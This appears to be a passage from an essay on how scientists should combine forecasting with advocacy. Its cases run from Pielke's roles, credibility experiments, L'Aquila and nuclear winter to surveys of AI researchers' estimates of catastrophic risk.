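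Schneider's critics also omitted his answer. He advised scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with articles and books that gave the caveats. He wanted them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. He also wanted them to say whether any probability they gave was objective or subjective, and what it was based on. Anyone who gives a probability of doom from AI could follow that last advice by adding a sentence saying that the number is a personal judgement.

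### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. tried to describe the choices open to a scientist in more detail in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished four roles, which the asteroid case can illustrate:

- A pure scientist publishes the orbit and takes no interest in how anyone uses it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials, such as whether the asteroid could hit Lagos.
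- An issue advocate argues for one course of action, such as launching a mission now.
- An honest broker sets out the whole range of options, including waiting for better data, and says what each would cost and achieve.

Pielke thought all four were legitimate. He objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Listeners then can't weigh the values involved, because the scientist has presented them as facts. Opponents of the policy also learn to attack the science, since defeating the policy seems to require it.

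The slogan about 12 years presents a value judgment as science when people use it to claim that science requires a particular law, since the deadline depends on a limit that politicians chose. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar when they included ending government climate research among the recommendations that their findings on the evidence "lead to". A finding that forecasts are poor could equally well be a reason to fund better ones. They stated their recommendations openly, but presented the values behind them as science.

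Honest brokers make value judgements too, because they have to decide which options to list and which are too silly or too costly to mention. Pielke thought committees of people with different views would usually do this better than one scientist. His scheme works best when an official is waiting for advice. A scientist who believes nobody is listening has a reason to become an advocate, and Pielke has no objection if she does so openly.

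### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect the public to stop believing them. The communication researcher John Kotcher sees a lot of pressure within science against anything that resembles advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Yet in most of the countries covered by *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, a majority wanted scientists to be more involved in society and policymaking. People may approve of this in general and still distrust a scientist who tells them what to do, so researchers have tested specific cases.

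In the summer of 2014, Kotcher and colleagues had American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. As a member of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*, the posts ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants trusted Wilson no less when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. They trusted him less only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants.

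The study tested reactions to only a single post by a stranger, and a well-known scientist who campaigns for years may face a different reaction. In the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

The nuclear result suggests that the particular proposal matters more than the act of proposing. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,453 Americans, who read a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either gave only facts, added a mild proposal such as signs about hand washing, or added a controversial one such as compulsory flu shots. Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility. The controversial proposal on climate made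 no difference, and the mild one raised his credibility slightly. The on-screen scale had eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, though every participant saw the same fault.

Support for a political party seems to damage trust much more. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* far less. The survey then offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, and 37.1% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*. Reading about the endorsement lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points. It hardly changed opinions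 of Biden or Trump.

The endorsement also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reran the analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it spread to other scientists.

Studies of scientists' involvement in protest have produced conflicting results. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others only ordinary citizens took part. The scientist's involvement did not lower trust in environmental scientists, reduce support for drilling, or increase donations to climate groups.

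Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* that activism can reduce a scientist's credibility. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, but agreed with the two about equally. In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist whom police had arrested at a railway blockade with one who taught and did research. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the credibility of the activist's findings 6.7 on average and the other scientist's 8.2. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

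The two teams made different comparisons, which may explain the conflict. Dablander and colleagues did not show participants a scientist who stayed out of politics, while every participant in the later study saw an activist and a non-activist one after the other. But the later study's two descriptions differed in more than activism. The scientist without an arrest "openly answers questions" and "provides evidence-based information", which would make anyone look credible. The activist in the first experiment said that he saw no strong divide between his research and his activism, so participants may have rated him lower because of that statement rather than the rallies.

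The table gives some of these effects in standard deviations so that they can be compared. The figures for Beall and colleagues are their results divided by the overall standard deviation of their credibility ratings.

| What the scientist or journal did | Compared with | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed compulsory flu shots (Beall and colleagues) | Facts only | −0.27 |
| Proposed a controversial climate law (Beall and colleagues) | Facts only | +0.01 |
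| Attended rallies (Thürmer and colleagues, competence) | Public lectures | −0.15 |
| Got arrested at a blockade (Thürmer and colleagues) | Teaching and research | −0.54 |
| Endorsed Biden (Zhang, Trump supporters) | New visual design | −0.85 |
| Endorsed Biden (Zhang, Biden supporters) | New visual design | +0.11 |

All these studies surveyed Americans soon after they had read a short text, so they don't show how long the effects last. Scientists also worry that their colleagues will doubt their ability to do objective work, according to *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists. The surveys can't show whether that fear is justified because they cover only the public.

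There is much less evidence on warnings about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

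The attendees had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Newcomers and experts may have differed because the event taught newcomers arguments the experts already knew, or because newcomers are easier to sway. The survey did not measure whether the audience trusted the speakers more or less for being advocates.

None of these studies measured whether advocates make worse forecasts. A scientist can lose or keep the trust of half the country regardless of whether the forecast was accurate. To find out whether advocacy harms accuracy, researchers would have to score advocates and non-advocates on the same questions. The 2022 tournament came fairly close to this and found no link between worry and short-term accuracy.

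### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Experiments on advocacy usually feature a scientist who warns of danger. But a scientist or official who tells people not to worry is also making a forecast and influencing what they do, as happened before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy.

Small tremors had shaken the area for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had been predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists consider unproven. The authorities wanted to calm the public. On 31 March the government's commission on major risks met in the city for about an hour. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested people could relax with a glass of wine.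 Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had argued that the seven assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people without good grounds. Relatives testified that families had stayed in bed after a strong tremor instead of spending the night outdoors, as was the local custom. Many newspapers abroad nevertheless reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

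The claim about energy was false, since small tremors release far too little to prevent a large earthquake. A swarm of tremors raises the chance of a large one, perhaps a hundredfold, though the chance on any given day usually stays below 1%. "A large earthquake is unlikely this week, but more likely than normal" would have been an accurate forecast. The forecast of "no danger" was inaccurate, and it would have been just as unjustified if the earthquake had never come.

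The formula for the threshold shows why the difference mattered. Evacuating a city of 70,000 people for weeks is so expensive that a probability well below 1% might not justify it. Spending one night in a car is a minor hardship for a family. If they think that being indoors during a strong earthquake would be 10,000 times as bad as a wasted night outside, their threshold is about 0.01%. With an honest estimate of the probability, the authorities could have kept the city open while cautious families slept outdoors. De Bernardinis instead gave everyone the same answer, which is the mistake Jeffrey had warned about with the vaccine.

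Predictions about AI raise the same issue. A company that tells the public its new system is safe is making a forecast, and it should have to give a probability and its reasons, just as a pessimist should. Errors would also affect the company and the public differently, because the company would lose a great deal from a delay, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

### Keeping the forecast apart from the cause

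A forecaster who also wants to campaign can publish her forecast before she recommends anything, preferably in a separate document, so that readers can accept one without the other. If she puts the risk at 2% in March and supports a law in June, it is harder to accuse her of choosing 2% to justify the law. She may still have had the law in mind when she made the forecast, but once it is published, readers can see if she changes the number just before a vote and ask why.

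A forecaster who also recommends action should state the level of risk that would justify it. If the forecaster writes, "I put the risk at 2%, and I think we should act at anything above 1%," an opponent can dispute the estimate of the risk separately from the judgment about when to act.

She should also say beforehand what would change her forecast, and by roughly how much. The asteroid network did something similar when it decided in advance which probabilities would trigger another notice. A forecaster of AI catastrophe can do this too, even though she has no orbit to recompute. She could write, for example, that she would halve her estimate if researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably and found the intended ones in three generations of models. An advocate who can't name any such finding gives listeners some reason to think that her forecast is based on her values rather than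 on evidence.

Disclosing interests is familiar advice, but it is uncomfortable to follow. It applies to everyone in the dispute over AI, including the founders of Mechanize, whose company would suffer from a ban, and Yudkowsky and Soares, whose institute raises money to work on the danger they describe. Yet the two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose credibility with the public. The effect seemed to depend on whether the audience shared those values and whether the conclusion went against the scientist's own values. An AI researcher who owns shares in an AI company and still warns about its product may therefore gain credibility by mentioning the shares. A shareholder who calls the product safe will probably lose credibility with some listeners by mentioning them, but those listeners need the information to judge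 how closely to check her work.

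## What distinguishes a scientific controversy from a political movement?

A factual claim is scientifically controversial if competent people still dispute it, and it has led to a political movement if people have organised to change policy because of it. Some claims meet both conditions, some meet only one, and some meet neither. Green and Armstrong treated the two as alternatives when they wrote that the global warming alarm looked more like a political movement than a scientific controversy.

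| | Nobody has organised for a policy | People have organised for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people dispute the claim | Continental drift, 1912 to the mid-1960s | Harm from second-hand tobacco smoke, early 1980s |
| Competent people largely agree | The path of asteroid 2024 YR4, since early 2026 | The claim that a vaccine causes autism, today |

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils, but couldn't explain what would move a continent. Geologists argued about his theory for half a century, but no political movement formed around it because no law depended on whether he was right.

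Second-hand smoke was the subject of both a scientific controversy and a political movement. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women whose husbands smoked heavily died of lung cancer about twice as often as the wives of non-smokers. An American study of the same year found little increase, so researchers had conflicting evidence to argue about. Campaigners were already demanding smoke-free workplaces, and cigarette companies had organised against them.

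The claim that vaccines cause autism began with a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Discover's *Will the Vaccine-Autism Saga Finally End?* says that the paper was based on 12 children, nine of them autistic, and that it triggered a decline in the vaccine's use in Britain. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of children found no link, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. A month later, according to Scientific American's *Impact Factor*, the public debate was still raging, so a movement can evidently outlast the scientific dispute that started it.

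### Does the grid hold?

A case can change category over time. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and the scientific dispute faded while the campaigns continued. A case can also belong to different categories in different places. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) cites climate change as an issue that is controversial in the United States but not in Europe, although the physical facts are the same in both.

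The grid also works only for one claim at a time. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet but still dispute how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, and they have no special authority on how high a carbon tax should be. Whether "climate change" is a scientific controversy therefore depends on which of these questions is meant.

More seriously, the cell for settled claims with a movement includes both the false claim that vaccines cause autism and the true claim that smoking causes lung cancer, since people campaigned over both long after most experts had stopped arguing. So even if Green and Armstrong had proved that the global warming alarm was a political movement, they would not have shown that the warming forecast was wrong.

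It can also be hard to decide who is competent. *If you're going to critique science, be scientific about it* (2025), a guest post on Retraction Watch, defends a disputed vaccine study by Anthony Mawson and a co-author. It argues that Mawson's job outside a university has no clear relevance to whether the study is valid. That is logically right, but a parent who can't check the statistics has little else to judge the study by.

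The philosopher Ernan McMullin let scientists' views determine what counts as a scientific controversy. In his definition, quoted in Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), a scientific controversy exists only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. He stressed that a controversy happens at a particular place and time and isn't just a relation between evidence and a hypothesis. By this definition, continental drift was hardly a controversy in the United States in the 1940s, when few geologists there took it seriously, though it had able defenders in Britain and South Africa. The definition therefore identifies whether scientists are arguing about a question, but they can stop arguing before the evidence settles it.

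### How disputes end

McMullin distinguished three ways a scientific controversy can end. It reaches resolution when evidence and argument settle it. It reaches closure when something else ends it, such as a law or a court ruling. It reaches abandonment when the participants lose interest.

The controversy over continental drift was resolved after researchers in the 1960s found matching magnetic stripes in the sea floor on either side of mid-ocean ridges, as they would expect if new crust were spreading outwards. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years. The dispute over a 2011 report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light ended more quickly. Most physicists suspected an error, and SMU's *Scientific Controversy and Denialism* recounts that a cable problem had upset the timing.

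The clearest cases of closure involve questions that facts alone can't settle. Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) include the classification of homosexuality as a disease among their four main examples. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973, and its members voted to uphold the decision the next year. Research had weakened the case for calling it an illness, but what counts as an illness is partly a matter of values, which may be why a vote could settle the question.

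Vallverdú objects that McMullin's categories rarely occur separately, because regulators, companies and the public often join a dispute and may leave it at different times. The vaccine case supports this objection, since epidemiologists reached resolution but many parents did not. Some sociologists go further and deny that anyone can separate science from society. If they are right, the grid's two questions are really one question. McMullin (1981), in *The Rational and the Social*, took a position between these sociologists and the philosophers who presume that scientists decide rationally. The neutrino case supports his position. Money and reputations may have influenced how hard people looked for the error, but repairing the cable would have removed the anomaly regardless of who funded the work.

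### Invented controversies

People can also make a dispute look open after experts have mostly settled it. Leah Ceccarelli (2010), a scholar of rhetoric, calls this a manufactured controversy in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*. She compared three cases: doubt about global warming, the South African government's doubt that HIV causes AIDS, and the campaign to teach "intelligent design" alongside evolution. In the first two, the supposed controversy served to delay a policy. In the third, campaigners used it to demand a new policy, arguing that schools should teach both sides.

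The tactic works because journalists, courts and schools think it fair to hear two sides. Scientists look dogmatic if they refuse to debate, but debating gives the impression that experts are evenly split. Ceccarelli adds that many scientists arrogantly dismiss their opponents, which confirms what those opponents say about them.

Ceccarelli's evidence of intent comes mainly from leaked documents. A 1969 tobacco company memo contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as a means of establishing a controversy. Her newspaper article *Defenders of science shouldn't let the sophists carry the day* also cites the Republican adviser Frank Luntz, who admitted that the disagreement about warming was fading but urged politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty.

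Inconsistent standards of proof can also be evidence that a dispute is political rather than scientific. Before Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa, he argued that AIDS patients should get even unproven drugs, because it was unethical to wait for certainty. As president, he withheld drugs because the science was uncertain.

A memo can show that someone wanted a controversy, but the charge that a controversy was manufactured also requires evidence that experts agreed. The public can perceive a controversy without any conspiracy. The philosopher David Harker uses "created controversy" for cases in which experts broadly agree while the public perceives deep uncertainty. A journalist who habitually gives both sides equal time could create that impression. Harker's cases include genetically modified crops, where many of the doubters are environmental campaigners rather than companies.

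### The organised opposition to climate science

Some doubt about global warming came from real disagreement among scientists, even as politicians exploited it. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), most climate scientists of the early 1980s saw themselves as uncertain to various degrees, "groping about in a fog". Sherwood Idso, a respected scientist, argued that more carbon dioxide would help crops and do no harm to the climate. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that warming could be catastrophic, and within days a National Academy of Sciences report took a much calmer view. Reagan administration officials used the Academy's report to call the EPA's warning alarmist.

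Organised opposition grew out of think tanks that conservatives had founded in the 1970s to fight all kinds of regulation, and fossil-fuel companies took the lead on climate. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2000) analysed what prominent conservative think tanks published on their websites between 1990 and 1997. They found three main claims: that the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, that warming would bring substantial benefits, and that policies against it would do more harm than good.

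These are denials of the three forecasts that Armstrong compared to the legs of a stool. Someone could honestly believe all three denials. But McCright and Dunlap noticed that the think tanks treated the science as less and less certain while becoming surer that regulation would do harm. That claim also depends on long-range forecasts, and people who distrust climate models should distrust economic models at least as much.

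The best-known account of this opposition, *Merchants of Doubt* by the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011), argues that a small group of well-connected scientists misled the public about one danger after another, from tobacco smoke to global warming. Its best evidence is the repetition. A physicist might have good reasons to doubt one finding outside his field, but it would be a strange coincidence if he had good reasons to doubt every finding that led to regulation.

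However, the charge is easy to misuse. Asterisk complains that the book recast ordinary uncertainty as denial, and that activists now call people "deniers" who accept the science but oppose the Green New Deal or want more nuclear power. Even William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, has faced the accusation that his work enabled denial. Calling these people deniers mistakes a disagreement about policy for one about science. It also discourages scientists from publishing results that opponents might quote. Oreskes and Conway can answer that later misuse doesn't make the original charge false, and the tobacco memo alone shows that some companies deserved it.

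### How an alarm can grow without new evidence

Accounts of manufactured doubt explain why people may ignore a real danger. Sceptics about catastrophe prefer two accounts of the opposite error.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, starts from the psychological finding that people judge a danger to be more likely when examples come to mind easily. Repeating a warning brings examples to mind, so more people believe it and repeat it. Some people infer from the number of believers that there must be evidence, while others keep their doubts to themselves for fear of looking heartless. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start this process deliberately. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside buried chemical waste. They argue that publicity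 drove the government's response there far more than evidence of illness did.

A consensus may be based on little evidence. In an invented example, residents of a town begin with even odds that their water is dangerous. Each has one private clue, which is twice as likely to be right as wrong. The first two to speak have clues that point to danger, and they say the water is dangerous. The third has a clue that points to safety, but the first two clues outweigh it, so she says the water is dangerous too. Everyone after her reasons the same way. A thousand people may end up agreeing on the basis of two clues, which justify odds of only 4 to 1.

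This process can occur whether or not the danger is real, and the same steps could have led the residents to a false consensus that they were safe. People also repeat warnings about real dangers, and publicists promote them. Showing that a belief spread through a cascade therefore removes only one reason for holding it, which is that many other people do.

In *Moral Panics* (1994), the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria for a related pattern, the moral panic: heightened concern about some behaviour, hostility towards the people blamed for it, wide agreement that the threat is serious, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the panic starts and ends quickly. The American scare of the 1980s about a secret network of satanic cults abusing children meets all five, and investigators found no evidence that the network existed.

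Concern about climate change fits the pattern of a moral panic badly, since it has lasted for decades and has risen along with the temperature. The larger problem is that calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing roughly how big the danger is. Statistics exist for drug use and crime, but the size of the danger from an unprecedented catastrophe is itself in dispute, so calling the concern a "moral panic" merely restates the sceptic's conclusion.

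### How can a lay person choose between experts?

Most people can't check an ice core or a climate model. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what independent judges think of them, as shown by degrees and awards, for example
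- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman didn't think a novice should judge a claim just by how many experts agree with it. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he said, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman was most hopeful about track records, because a novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happened. Track records help least with a catastrophe that has never happened, though forecasters can build a record on related events.

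Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, was more optimistic. In a 2011 article on lay assessments of scientific testimony, she argued that an ordinary person with access to the web can judge who deserves trust on global warming. She would first ask whether a speaker does research in the field. She would then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations taken out of context, and of irresponsibility, such as repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, she would check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

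Her method works well for climate, which has an established field with thousands of researchers. When a subject is new, people may disagree about which field it belongs to, and specialists may have chosen it because they already feared the danger. Excluding careless speakers can also produce a tidy consensus if the standard is applied strictly to only one side. Armstrong and colleagues failed one of Anderson's tests when they quoted fragments of Schneider's remark in the wrong order, but activists did no better when they turned 2030 into a deadline for catastrophe.

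### Signs that an outsider can look for

These accounts suggest six things to look for in a dispute. None proves anything alone, because both true and false warnings attract campaigners, donors and loyal supporters.

| Sign | What suggests an honest dispute over facts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Both sides name the same result as decisive | Nobody can safely run the decisive test of some dangers, and a doubter can always demand an impossible one |
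| Revision after failed predictions | People who were wrong say so and change their estimates | A sound theory can produce a bad forecast, and constant small changes can protect a bad theory |
| Answers to critics | Each side replies to the other's best objections | Good debaters look better than good scientists, and some objections aren't worth a reply |
| Factual and policy views | Some people accept the danger but reject the policy | A real danger is a good reason to want the policy |
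| Funding | Findings stay the same when the funder changes | Research nearly always has a funder, and an interested one can still pay for a correct result |
| Treatment of defectors | People who change their minds keep their jobs and go on publishing | Colleagues also avoid cheats, who may then claim to be martyrs |

People's factual and policy views can match even when nobody is biased. If one honest person puts a risk at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%, they will probably want different laws. It is more suspicious when a person's politics predict their view of the facts before they have looked at the evidence. For example, an opinion about smog rules is no evidence about carbon dioxide, but the American Institute of Physics notes that by the early 1980s one could often guess from someone's opinion of any kind of environmental regulation whether they expected global warming.

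### Nuclear winter

On Halloween 1983, a group of atmospheric scientists held a press conference to announce that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. Their most prominent spokesman was Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television programmes. The American Institute of Physics calls the group's aim "frankly political", because the scientists meant to strengthen a mass movement organised to get governments to cut their nuclear arsenals.

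The technical paper appeared in *Science* that December. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan argued that bombs would set cities on fire and that hot air would carry the soot above the rain that normally washes it out, where it would block sunlight for months. They calculated that a 5,000-megaton war would lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their model was a single column of air, with no winds and no ocean to supply warmth, and they acknowledged that the sea would reduce the cooling near coasts.

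Politics affected both sides. Some of the scientists who made the forecast worked for the government and felt pressure not to attract attention. When they were forbidden to put "nuclear war" in the title, one of them suggested "nuclear winter", which publicized the forecast much better. From the beginning, people's views of the forecast mostly followed their views of disarmament. That is a bad sign, because whether disarmament is desirable has no bearing on how high soot will rise. One exception was Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who in 1985 accepted that nuclear winter was possible and presented it as another argument for missile defence.

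Scientists had a better record of revising their claims. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson had published early results that supported the nuclear winter theory. In 1986, using a model with winds and oceans, they reported summer cooling roughly a third as large as the 1983 figure and rejected the idea that the cold after a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. They also rejected Sagan's claim that the climate would collapse beyond a threshold of around 500 to 2,000 warheads, which he had used to argue how far governments should cut their arsenals. Sagan sharply disputed the new results, but Thompson and Schneider kept publishing, and Schneider remained a leading climate scientist. In 1990 the five scientists who had produced the 1983 figure also published milder estimates, with average summer cooling of 10–20°C over northern land.

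A public test came in January 1991, as Iraqi forces prepared to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, one of the scientists whom Oreskes and Conway criticise, replied that it would rise about 900 metres and rain out within days. More than 600 wells burned. The smoke mostly rose to around 3,000 metres, and sometimes twice that. Singer was wrong about the height but right about the more important question, because the effects stayed largely within the Gulf region. A reader who had ignored him because of his allies would have missed the better forecast.

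Sagan admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), where he wrote that temperatures had dropped by 4–6°C over the Gulf but little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. His defenders say that separate oil fires are a poor model of a burning city, whose fires could merge and push smoke much higher. They are probably right, but the defence would be stronger if Sagan had said this before the wells burned. The failed prediction counts heavily against his judgement of smoke plumes and somewhat less against the 1983 theory, which concerned far larger fires.

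Later evidence is mixed. In 2017, forest fires in British Columbia sent smoke to about 12 km, and over the next two months sunlight warmed the soot and lifted the plume to about 23 km. This rise confirmed one step of the nuclear winter theory. But the fires produced only roughly 6,000 tonnes of soot, about 2% of the 0.3 million tonnes or so of smoke. Forecasts of a nuclear winter assume thousands of times as much soot.

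In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes the study as a replay of the 1983 work with modern climate models. Two different models gave freezing summer temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Both runs assumed that 150 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which makes their agreement less impressive.

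Competent people now disagree about that assumption. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay low and wash out. The climatologist Alan Robock, Toon and others answered that Reisner's team had modelled an American suburb with far less to burn than a dense Asian city. Both sides had published their assumptions and replied to specific objections. They also agreed that the answer depended largely on the amount of fuel and the strength of the fires, so they had the beginnings of a shared test.

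Each side can criticize the other's funding, but that doesn't help determine how much fuel there is in Karachi. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, has paid for much of the work by Robock's and Toon's groups.

In 2021, Congress asked for an outside review, which the National Academies published on 25 June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, and left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every step from the bombs to the effects on society. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article in *Arms Control Today*, is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided".

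The National Academies did the study under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports advice to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Given the sponsor, a suspicious reader may wonder about that advice. It is sound for estimating what is likely, though a government also needs to know how bad the worst case could be. But a sponsor who wanted reassurance would have preferred a finding that the effects were small, and the committee didn't make one.

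Nuclear winter is therefore still a scientific controversy, more than forty years after Sagan's campaign and long after the mass marches for disarmament ended. The committee recommended that American agencies support projects in which different teams model the same problems and compare results. If the teams start with the same bombs, buildings and weather and get similar forecasts, the dispute is mostly about what would burn, which surveyors can measure. If the forecasts still differ, the disagreement comes from how the models treat fire and smoke, and observations of the next large forest fire can help show which models are wrong.

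## Which description fits the dispute over AI catastrophe?

The dispute over AI catastrophe is both a scientific controversy and a political movement, and unlike in the dispute over nuclear winter, the two are growing at the same time. Well-known researchers give probabilities of disaster that differ by a factor of thousands, and two rival political networks spent more than $100 million on the American elections of November 2026. How well each description fits depends on whether the claim is that AI already does serious harm, that people could lose control of it, or that it could kill everyone.

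### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

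For one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone, because the question also covers outcomes that people would survive.

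The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean had risen by only about two points, from the 16.2% reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A headline based on the median could truthfully report that researchers' fears had doubled. The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and a few changed minds can then push it to 10%.

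A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The political commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. That goes too far, because most of the respondents don't think the risk is negligible. About three-quarters put it at 1% or higher, which nobody would accept for a bridge.

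Famous researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists mix answers to different questions. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 46%, but in his 2023 post that was the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%.

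Wording also had a large effect on the survey's forecasts of progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 (in 2016 the date was 2061). When they were asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, even though machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

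Most respondents also worried more about other dangers. 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years about AI spreading false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Portfolio points out that someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday problems, but a person who really expected a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it. Some of the 10% answers may come from people who had hardly thought about the question before they were asked.

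### Who answers a survey about doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Conditional questions can be unbiased; astronomers, for example, estimate how much damage an asteroid would do if it hit. But if other critics declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her methods.

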